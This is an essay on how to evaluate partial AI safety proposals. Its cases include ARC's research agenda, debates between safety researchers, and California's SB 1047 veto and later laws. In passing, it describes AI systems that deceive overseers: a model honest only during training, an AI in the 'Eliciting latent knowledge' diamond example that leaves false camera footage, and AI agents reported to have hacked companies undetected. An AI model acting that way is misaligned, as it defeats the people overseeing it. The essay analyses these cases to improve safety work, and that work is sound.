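# How to judge an imperfect AI safety proposal when nothing better is on offer

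## The problem of judging an incomplete safety proposal

People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence have proposed many plans, policies, laws and research programmes to reduce those risks. Hardly any of these proposals would remove the danger, and the people who wrote them tend to admit this. Funders, officials, companies and researchers still have to decide which ones to back.

Suppose a funder is evaluating the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. In *Returning to ARC*, its founder, Paul Christiano (2026), explained why he had come back to run it. ARC is trying to build mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of a model's behaviour derived from the arithmetic inside it rather than from its test results. With such an explanation, a developer could predict how the model would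 act in situations outside its training. The developer might catch, for instance, a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training, and could then train the next version to avoid the predicted behaviour.

Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers redundant. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover (AI systems permanently escaping human control) by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

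The funder would be paying for something that will probably miss its main target and would leave the danger almost unchanged. But cutting the chance of a takeover by 0.4 percentage points is a lot for one organisation, if the figure is anywhere near right. The figure is a guess by Christiano, who is in charge. He is well placed to make it because the OpenAI Foundation has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, and he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But he has a personal stake in the estimate, having committed his next six months to the project.

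### Three questions that people run together

The funder might ask whether ARC's programme is good enough, meaning that it would leave the risk low enough to carry on building more powerful systems. On Christiano's own numbers it would not, since a 19.6% chance of takeover would remain.

Whether ARC's programme is better than its absence is a separate question. Answering it requires estimating what would probably happen if nobody supported the proposal, including what other people would then do. David Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left with deep doubts about the programme, still thinks it is better than nothing. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he sees a decent chance that the research will produce some neat practical technique along the way.

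Matolcsi does not think ARC is the best use of scarce money and talent. He calls research built on a big plan that is very unlikely to work, in the hope of useful by-products, "somewhat useful, but suboptimal". He holds, without contradiction, that ARC is not good enough, that it is better than nothing, and that most people could do more good elsewhere.

Christiano's answers are no, yes and yes, because he thinks very few other options compete with ARC. He and Matolcsi judge the work by the same rule but disagree about how likely the ambitious plan is to succeed. Matolcsi reports that ARC's staff usually give it a 10–20% chance, and he agrees that such odds would make the work clearly worth doing. His own estimate is much lower, and he thinks the staff would find other jobs if they shared it.

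Matolcsi's low number reflects a technical worry about model behavior that has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the texts it learned from do so, and no study of its workings will turn up a deeper reason. If researchers accept brute facts like this, they need a way to avoid accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked" as another. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano replied that ARC's plan had changed. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world. He says this makes the plan bolder and easier to prove wrong. But in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he concedes that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

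In the same discussion he describes what he considers one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC is a backup for that case. In the remaining 70–80%, existing methods could work in principle, but developers might apply them so poorly that a takeover happens anyway. Someone who can improve how a company applies those methods may do more good there than at ARC. This is a reason for that person to work elsewhere, but it doesn't weaken the case for ARC's existence.

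ARC's programme is also a partial measure, a safety proposal that would lower the risk without removing it even if it worked as intended. Its low chance of working is a separate weakness. A rule requiring companies to report accidents might be nearly certain to work and still do little to prevent AI takeover, while ARC's plan would, on Christiano's account, do a great deal if it succeeded. Critics often say "this won't solve the problem" of both, meaning that the reporting rule would achieve too little and that ARC's plan will probably fail.

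### Why the choice keeps coming up

No existing safety method is accepted in the field as sufficient for AI systems much more capable than people. Christiano sorts most current research into three families: shaping what models learn from training, blocking malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He thinks the methods for shaping models might all fail together if very capable models learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers arrange the details. The methods for blocking malicious behaviour might fail together once people cannot recognise a malicious act even when somebody points to it. Detection helps only if developers can respond effectively to the misalignment they find.

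One reader of Christiano's post thought this too generous and doubted that any technique companies now use has a chance of scaling further. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) is much more hopeful about the outcome, but he too says that researchers do not yet know how to make AI systems reliably follow their specifications when an adversary supplies part of the input. He expects safety to need many imperfect layers, as computer security does, rather than a single brilliant idea. If he is right, people will be choosing among partial measures for as long as the problem lasts.

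Meanwhile, AI development continues, even during what the press calls a pause. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. His essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people and conceded that models have become harder to monitor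 as they have grown more capable. It also said that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Anthropic's delay is a partial measure too, and how good it looks depends on the baseline. The company says it is spending the time on better security and alignment, so the fair comparison is with the same model trained six weeks earlier behind weaker defences, not with a world in which everyone stops. The delay is also smaller than "pause" suggests. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research inside the company continues and will recover some of the lost time. A legislator who heard only the headline might conclude that the companies have the danger under control. That would be false comfort, which arises when people treat a partial measure as good enough because it is better than nothing,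 and so believe a danger is better handled than it is.

### The main positions

*Success without dignity* (Karnofsky, 2023) argues for backing useful interventions without a complete plan. Holden Karnofsky, who for years directed grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows from here and makes no surprising discoveries. He does not find that chance acceptable, but it means an intervention can be useful without being part of a complete plan. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because the company won't exist unless they act and several specific things go right. Karnofsky doubts that AI risk is like that, so he prefers to speak of a playbook, a set of moves that people can try separately, doing more of whatever works.

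He favors alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. Even a little success with any one of these helps, more success helps more, and this holds even if everyone neglects the others.

Standards are the best example of this reasoning. Karnofsky imagines a voluntary rule under which a company must not deploy or greatly scale up a model with certain dangerous abilities unless it can show strong security and alignment. The rule is vague, companies can pick a lenient auditor, and a company that abandons the rule only has to say so. He still expects it to do some good, because breaking it brings bad publicity and upsets staff, and because it rewards whoever finds a cheap way to comply. With luck, a government later copies the rule and enforces it.

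Karnofsky grants that such rules might slow the careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comment Karnofsky passes on as reasonable, adds a harder objection. If the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold each year, a company that ignores the rule and has a sixteenth of the leaders' resources will reach their present level in about two years (4 × 4 = 16). A rule that most companies obey therefore gains only a little time. Shulman thinks that time is worth having, but only if somebody uses it to find a better solution, so standards depend on alignment research more than the playbook idea suggests. Karnofsky regards helping an AI company as the riskiest of his moves, and he discloses a personal interest in it because his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in the company.

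Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject Karnofsky's starting point. They think failure is close to certain by default, and that most proposals avoid the hard part, controlling a system clever enough to defeat the people checking it. Soares has made this criticism of one alignment plan after another. In notes to his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith quotes the institute's January 2024 strategy update, which reports that both men want people to stop attempting technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, and instead to enhance human minds and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. As Carlsmith understands the institute's strategy, a global halt to frontier AI development would come before that.

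Yudkowsky is willing to accept imperfect proposals. Carlsmith's notes also record him saying he would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He has proposed scoring efforts by how far they shift the log-odds of survival, a scale on which small gains in probability count when survival is very unlikely. He objects that most proposals produce no gain at all. If ten safeguards all depend on people noticing a deception, a system that can deceive people gets past all ten.

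Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He aims to improve civilisation's handling of the problem at the margin, wherever the expected value is highest, and he distinguishes this from ensuring safety however hard the problem proves to be. Yet he finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to approaches that amount to accepting death in that case. A vague voluntary standard is most useful if alignment is moderately difficult and a bit more care would be enough to succeed, while ARC's research is most useful if alignment is so difficult that the usual methods fail. A funder who cannot decide between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, and does not know how difficult alignment is, can reasonably support both kinds of work.

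Others doubt that the danger is large enough to justify costly measures. Some say the stories of AI takeover read like poor science fiction, and ask for a detailed, believable account of how a takeover would happen. The request is fair but hard to meet, because a system much cleverer than people would presumably find routes that people had not thought of, and some researchers hesitate to publish the ones they have thought of.

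Barak offers a more developed argument for calm, though he also says that AI safety will not take care of itself. He holds that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today the country is a poor outcast. Likewise, humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence if better-behaved systems command more computing power. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which may not hold if training pushes all advanced models towards the same bad behaviour, as Christiano thinks possible. The systems people rely on for defence might then be misaligned too.

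Suppose somebody puts the chance of takeover at 1% and accepts that ARC would remove the same fiftieth of it. The risk would then fall from 1% to 0.98%, one-twentieth of Christiano's gain. Having ARC would still be better than not having it, but other uses of the money would look stronger by comparison, and so would the benefits that a slowdown would postpone. OpenAI lists scientific discoveries, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks among those benefits.

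### The order of judgement

An incomplete safety proposal is easier to judge in a set order. The first step is to establish the baseline, because every later estimate is a difference from it. The second is to read the proposal charitably, which means taking the strongest version its authors would recognise as theirs and separating the flaws that destroy its benefit from those that somebody could repair. This step comes before estimating the proposal's effect because there is no point in estimating the effect of a version nobody intends to carry out. The third is to estimate how much risk the proposal removes and subtract any harm it does, including any false comfort it gives. Research with no results yet needs separate treatment, since much of its value may lie in what another year of work would reveal.

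The decision about what support to give should come last. A funder who agrees with Matolcsi about ARC might decline to fund it but still praise it publicly, or offer a small grant tied to a test. Two proposals are good cases for testing the whole procedure: the scaling policies under which AI companies have promised, since 2023, to match dangerous capabilities with safeguards, and the AI 2040 Plan A proposal of July 2026.

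## Comparing the proposal with what would happen without it

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom had a month to sign or veto it. AI companies would have gone on training larger models either way. After a veto, Congress might have acted, or the bill's author could have introduced another bill. Choosing to do nothing therefore relies on a forecast of what all these people will do, which can be as wrong as any forecast of what a law will achieve. People who prefer to do nothing should write down what they expect to happen, just as supporters should write down what they expect from the bill.

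### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It also covered versions of those models on which another company had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

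Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for managing catastrophic risks) and ensure it could fully shut the model down. It would also have had to hire outside auditors, report safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general would have received the plans and could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. TheZvi, who supported the bill, thought in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that this was less demanding than it sounds, since it mostly required developers to have a policy, state it and follow it.

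In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Several leading companies, including Anthropic, already had the kind of safety policy the bill required. Others had none, and nothing stopped a company from misrepresenting its policy or its test results. The bill would have made every large developer write a policy and be honest about it. Courts could also have considered the quality of that policy when deciding whether a company was liable for a disaster, which would have given companies a reason to write a good one.

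Anthropic also worried that state officials might issue rigid guidance in a field with few settled methods, that the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred, and that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short. It thought these burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because a company that already has a safety policy loses less from such a law than a rival that must create one.

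### Writing down the baseline

A baseline should record who is likely to act next, what rival proposals exist, what waiting costs and what people could undo later.

In 2024 the main disagreement about who would act next was over whether Congress would. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called California's bill premature and objected that it would duplicate federal efforts. Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might be the best place to handle national security risks, but feared that Congress would not act in time. SB 1047 would have added little if federal rules were coming anyway, but if Congress was as slow as Anthropic feared, California's law might have been the only binding one in the country for years.

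The baseline should also include what companies would do without the law. Anthropic already had a safety plan, so SB 1047 would mostly have added enforcement, whereas a company without a plan would have had to create one. Crediting the bill with every safety plan in the industry would therefore have overstated its effect.

An alternative proposal counts only if somebody could realistically carry it out. Often the most likely alternative is an amended version of the same measure. Anthropic at first offered to support California's SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it, and lawmakers then dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Governor Newsom could not amend the bill once it reached him, so his realistic alternatives were a new bill in 2025, non-binding federal guidance, and the narrower AI laws he was already signing.

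Anthropic expected that criminals or hostile states might be able to misuse AI seriously within one to three years. A California law signed in September usually takes effect the following January, so waiting for the next year's bill would delay protection by about a year. If the danger were spread evenly over three years, that delay would eliminate a third of the protection. The loss would be smaller if most of the danger came at the end. Waiting would also give legislators another year of evidence.

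Lawmakers can amend a bad law or pass a vetoed bill a year later, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that happened in the meantime. This is a reason to act early, though a weaker one than it first appears, because laws are harder to change once agencies and companies have adapted to them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, and those that delay may leave people exposed to serious risks.

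A complete baseline can be very short. To use invented numbers, a careful opponent of SB 1047 might have estimated in September 2024 that by the end of 2026 there was a 50% chance California would have a narrower law, a 10% chance Congress would have passed a binding one instead, and a 40% chance neither would have acted. A supporter who found this too optimistic could have said which number was wrong, and everyone could have compared the estimates with what had happened by the end of 2026.

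### Two ways of avoiding the comparison

Some people reject a real option because an ideal one would be better. The economist Harold Demsetz called this the nirvana approach. His target, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that governments should pay for more research because private markets invest too little in it compared with an ideal economy. Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that a gap between the market and an ideal does not show that government would do better, since real governments have faults too. He argued for comparing the market as it is with the government as it is, which he called the comparative institution approach.

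Demsetz named three more specific errors that he thought the nirvana approach led people into, and the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists them. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is assuming that the alternative has no faults. A critic commits it by rejecting audits because AI companies choose their own auditors, while assuming that state inspectors would be expert and independent. The "free lunch" fallacy is ignoring the resources needed to remove a fault, as when somebody demands exhaustive tests of every small model without asking who would run them. The "people could be different" fallacy is treating ordinary human behaviour as a defect that good policy could remove, as in an AI safety plan that works only if companies lose interest in beating each other.

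Supporters of a proposal can make the same mistake by comparing a bill that is enforced wisely and exactly as written with the present, flaws included. Rejecting a decent measure for a better one can be reasonable if the better one is a real option, which critics can test by asking who would carry it out and by when. AI 2040 Plan A asks its critics for this kind of comparison.

The opposite error is to accept a measure just because the situation is urgent. The British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* made this error famous in 1988 as the politician's syllogism: something must be done, this is something, so this must be done. The argument fails because it would support any measure, including two that contradict each other. Applied to the dangers of AI, it would support both a ban on publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a law requiring companies to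 publish them. Urgency means that waiting does more harm, and the baseline should include that harm, but urgency does not show that a particular measure would improve on the baseline.

### Why fixing one fault can make things worse

A measure that corrects one fault and leaves the others alone is not necessarily an improvement, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). The best possible outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot hold, satisfying more of the others may move the world closer to the best outcome or further from it.

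Suppose a factory is the only maker of a product and can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars each. A unit costs $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage, which the factory does not pay for. The factory makes the most money by selling 40 units at $60 each. Because $60 also happens to be the full cost of a unit, including pollution, 40 units is the right amount, and the benefit to buyers exceeds the full cost by $800. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about pollution, competition drives the price down to $20 and output up to 80 units. Buyers value those units at $4,800 in total, but their full cost is also $4,800. Fixing one fault eliminates the $800 net benefit because the monopoly had been limiting output and therefore pollution, the other fault.

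AI policy has similar pairs of faults. Karnofsky, for example, fears that safety standards might slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Caution at one company does less good, or even harm, when its rivals have none. Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 partly for a similar reason. In his message of 29 September, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

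For a bill that covers only large models to make matters worse, it has to increase the danger from small ones. Developers might move dangerous work into small models to escape the rules, or legislators might stop worrying about them because a law now exists. If neither happens, small models are as dangerous as before and large ones are somewhat safer. Newsom did not explain how either would happen, so he showed that the bill had a gap but not that it would do harm. Lipsey and Lancaster's result is a reason to look for such side effects, but not to assume that every partial measure has one.

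### When it pays to hold out for something better

Suppose a weak measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, a strong one would cut it by 10, and accepting the weak measure would rule out the strong one. Holding out for the strong measure then reduces risk more on average only if the chance of getting it is above 20%, because a 20% chance of a 10-point cut averages out to 2 points. In general, the chance of getting the strong measure has to be greater than the weak measure's benefit divided by the strong one's.

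The result depends heavily on the assumption that accepting the weak measure rules out the strong one. Suppose instead that accepting leaves a probability *q* of getting the strong measure, which would replace the weak one. Accepting is then worth 10 points with probability *q* and 2 points otherwise, or 2 + 8*q* on average. If *q* is 10%, holding out is better only when *p* is more than 28%. If the weak measure does not reduce the chance of the strong one, holding out is never better. It is therefore worth investigating whether weak measures crowd out stronger ones before refusing one on those grounds.

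Delay also makes holding out less worthwhile. If the risk is spread evenly over five years and the strong measure arrives two years late, it prevents only three-fifths of the risk it otherwise would, or 6 points. Holding out is then better only if the chance of getting the strong measure is above 33%. But someone who holds out and fails may still be able to get the weak measure afterwards. If the chance of that is 50% and there is no delay, holding out is worth 1 + 9*p* points, where *p* is the chance of getting the strong measure, and it is the better choice if *p* is above about 11%.

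Small changes in the assumptions move the answer from 11% to 33%, so the calculation won't settle a close case. It is more useful for showing when an argument depends on an unlikely forecast. For example, someone who wants to reject a weak law because they hope for an international treaty should be willing to say how likely the treaty is.

### Did Newsom state his baseline?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without giving such a number, though he described part of a baseline. He pointed to federal guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing, to his agencies' study of AI threats to infrastructure, and to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month. He promised to work with the legislature and said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he didn't name a replacement bill or say when one might pass or how likely that was, and he didn't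 discuss whether legislators could have fixed SB 1047 after it became law.

Governor Newsom's office came closer to the nirvana fallacy than he did. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) quotes the office as saying that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution". No bill on offer was comprehensive, so that was no reason to prefer the alternatives. Newsom gave a better argument in his own message, where he said that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model while ignoring whether anyone was using it somewhere dangerous, and that this could hold back useful innovation. If those harms were large enough, California would have been better off with no law for a year than with SB 1047.

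Suppose the danger is spread evenly over three years, and a replacement law takes effect a year later than SB 1047 would have. Even if the replacement were certain to pass, it would have to do one and a half times as much good per year to match SB 1047. With a 50% chance of passing, it would have to do three times as much. Newsom could avoid this conclusion only by arguing that SB 1047 would have done little good on balance, which was his real disagreement with Anthropic.

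### What California did next

The replacement came fairly quickly. Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. That September, a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which drew on the report's recommendations and took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to a California Assembly committee (2025), developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and the bill protects employees who report certain risks. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break these rules. The law does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it does not link a company's liability for a disaster to the quality of its safety plan.

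Anthropic's 2024 letter warned that if the state required only transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 is a little stricter than such a law because a company that breaks its own published plan can face a penalty, but a company can still legally publish a weak plan and follow it.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws. Senate Bill 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires companies to have an audit. A company that gets one under SB 813 can cite it in court if it is sued over harm from its model, and the court must treat the audit as relevant but not decisive.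 According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a software trade group opposed both bills because national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills.

Nine days later the governor ordered a review of stronger measures. By then, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), people had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The review was to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that this revived an idea from the bill he had vetoed.

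The recommendations appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) called for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Under the emergency power described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe could order a company to halt a model at once, and the company could then ask a court to suspend the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wanted to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours.

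| Measure | Safety plan | Shutdown | Outside audits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Required | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Required | Within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Required and published | No requirement | No requirement | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | No new requirement | No requirement | Voluntary, under state rules | No new requirement |
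| November 2026 recommendations (not law) | Must meet state standards | Developer must show it can shut a model down, and the state can order it to | Required and continuous | Within 48 hours |

### Who was right about the veto?

SB 53 shows that Newsom's hope of a replacement was realistic. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that the law also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They call it a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later laws, but accept that California still needs better testing and fuller information about serious incidents. They are not entirely outsiders, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose report SB 53 drew on, and he now works at Anthropic.

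Newsom's reasons for the veto have held up less well. He objected to a threshold based on model size, but SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on companies with large revenues. The incidents that led to his 2026 order came from large frontier developers, not makers of small, specialised models. That is weak evidence about where the danger lies, because large companies receive more scrutiny and small ones may have had unreported incidents.

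Anthropic's baseline has proved more accurate than the Chamber's. No binding federal regime arrived to make state law redundant. In mid-2025, GovTech reported, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation. In December the President signed an order that threatened to override state laws, according to the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An enacted SB 1047 would have faced the same threats, so they were not purely a drawback of waiting. Anthropic's warning of serious misuse within one to three years also looks reasonable after the events described in Newsom's order, though those were attempts at biological weapons and not a successful attack.

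None of this proves that SB 1047 would have prevented the 2026 incidents. A shutdown switch does not help against an attack that nobody has noticed. Outside auditors might have found the weak controls that let agents escape, or they might have spent their time checking paperwork, as Anthropic feared. The state could also still act without the bill's liability rules. In November 2026 the attorney general sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

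The veto therefore delayed legislation in California by a year and lost several safeguards that Governor Newsom later wanted. The law that followed was too weak to justify those losses unless SB 1047 would have done serious harm. Newsom gave reasons to expect some harm but never estimated how much. On the evidence so far, Anthropic had the better argument, though we can't know how SB 1047 would have worked because it never took effect.

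Supporters of stronger regulation had to choose in 2025 between accepting SB 53 and holding out for something closer to SB 1047. Anyone who refused SB 53 because they thought it would close off stronger action would have been wrong. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was already reviewing a proposed ballot measure to create a state AI safety commission, and the November recommendations go beyond SB 1047 in several respects. The incidents of 2026 probably did more than SB 53 to bring this about, so it would be rash to conclude that weak laws generally lead to strong ones.

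California's legislators now face a similar choice over the November recommendations. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is much more explicit about his baseline than Newsom was in 2024. He argues that Congress lacks the votes to overcome a presidential veto, that it is unlikely to override California's rules, and that AI companies could not move their researchers out of the state within a few months. He considers a court challenge the greater danger. He also thinks that AI systems could be doing nearly all the development of their successors by the summer of 2027, so limits on this would have to be in place within three to nine months. That forecast is the least certain of his claims, and his case for haste depends mainly on it. If it is two years too early, California has time to test its new auditors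 before deciding how much power to give them.

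## Reading a proposal charitably and sorting its flaws

After writing down a baseline, a critic has to work out what the proposal says. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set aside the new risks that superintelligence might bring in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan from April of that year. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI that surpasses every human, and they treat it as a serious possibility. They postpone the problem because they expect AI to improve gradually enough for later work to deal with it. Postponing it may be a mistake, but a critic who says they overlooked superintelligence has misread the plan.

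### What charity requires

Philosophers first discussed charity as a problem of translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. If the linguist's dictionary makes them constantly assert obvious contradictions, the dictionary is probably wrong, because a mistranslation is more likely than people being that silly. In essays from the 1970s, Donald Davidson went further and argued that nobody can work out what other people believe without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. For example, if a man seems to believe that clouds are made of wood and found underground, he probably means something else by "clouds".

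Neither argument gives any reason to expect a plan to succeed. Davidson was writing about the many ordinary beliefs that people share, and he left room for errors with an understandable cause. Sensible people often make such errors when they forecast how a new technology will behave. A critic should therefore make an honest effort to find out what the people behind a proposal mean, but need not be optimistic that it will work.

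The simplest way for critics to check their reading of a proposal is to restate it and ask its authors whether they accept the restatement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, borrowing from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, set a higher standard, which is that the authors should wish they had put it that way themselves. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which a critic has to argue the other side's case so well that judges cannot tell the critic from a real supporter. Few critics of AI safety proposals do any of this. Part of the later argument over AI 2040 Plan A was about whether its critics had misread it.

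Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a view before attacking it. It is a good way to find out whether anything like the proposal could work, but the critic can end up judging a plan they invented themselves. For example, a friendly reader of Google's plan might add a treaty binding every developer to the same precautions. Shah and colleagues want broad agreement on safety standards and consider governance at least as important as technical work, but their plan contains no treaty.

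### Proposing and breaking

ARC's early work offers a good model for attacking a proposal once its meaning is clear. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. People judge the AI's plans by the camera footage it predicts. The AI might choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the picture is false, and the problem is how to train it to tell people so.

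Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder starts by training the AI to answer questions in easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hopes it will stay honest in hard ones. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to report whatever a person watching the footage would believe. In the easy cases those reports would match the honest answers, so the training cannot separate the two. In the hard cases the AI would report that the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks fine.

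The builder then asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and record what really happened. An AI that copies a fooled observer now gets answers wrong in training. The breaker then imagines an AI that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It would see through any trick a person could invent, but it might still give the wrong answer about a theft that exploits physics people do not know. The builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics, but the breaker points out that training those assistants might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. The breaker answers that this model might not include familiar things like diamonds, so people could not use it to say whether the diamond is there.

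The rules also constrain the breaker. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible. A failure counts only if the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

The same method works for policies and company plans. The critic restates the goal in words the authors accept, lists the conditions the proposal needs, and attacks them one at a time. After each attack, someone who wants the proposal to succeed can try to repair it. Attackers and defenders should be different people. Shah and colleagues recommend this for testing safeguards against misuse, because a team that attacks its own work is likely to miss the same flaws it missed while building it.

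Each remaining flaw is fatal, repairable, or a limit of scope. A fatal flaw removes the proposal's benefit, and nobody can repair it within the proposal. A repairable flaw does damage until someone changes the proposal. A limit of scope is a danger the proposal never set out to address. Suppose a rule requires AI companies to report accidents. If nobody can detect the accidents that matter most, the flaw may be fatal. If the deadline is too short for a proper investigation, legislators can lengthen it. If the rule does nothing about stolen models, that is a limit of scope. The class depends on the proposal's aim, so failing to prevent a takeover is a limit of scope for this rule but a fatal flaw in a plan for preventing takeovers.

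### When to attack the worst case

ARC's version of the game is deliberately harsh, since one plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues justify this by arguing that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. They add that worst-case thinking is fast, because researchers can test an idea on paper against a simple imagined AI instead of waiting for experiments.

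Attacking a proposal with worst cases makes sense when it has to withstand an intelligent opponent. A powerful AI that gains by fooling its overseers may look for the one case they ignored, so they can't rely much on that case having seemed improbable when they designed the safeguard. Worst-case attack also suits any proposal presented as a guarantee of safety.

Finding one case of failure is a poor test of a partial measure, because every partial measure fails in some case. A company could hide an accident from the regulator, but a reporting rule would still do good if most companies obeyed it. The critic should ask how often companies would hide accidents and how much good the rule would still do. Critics should also be patient with research too young to have results, though for other reasons. Even Christiano and colleagues keep some ideas that fail their test. They think it makes sense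 to install many independent sensors in their hypothetical vault, and they expect some of the simplest training methods to play a part in practice.

### Do most alignment plans miss the hard part?

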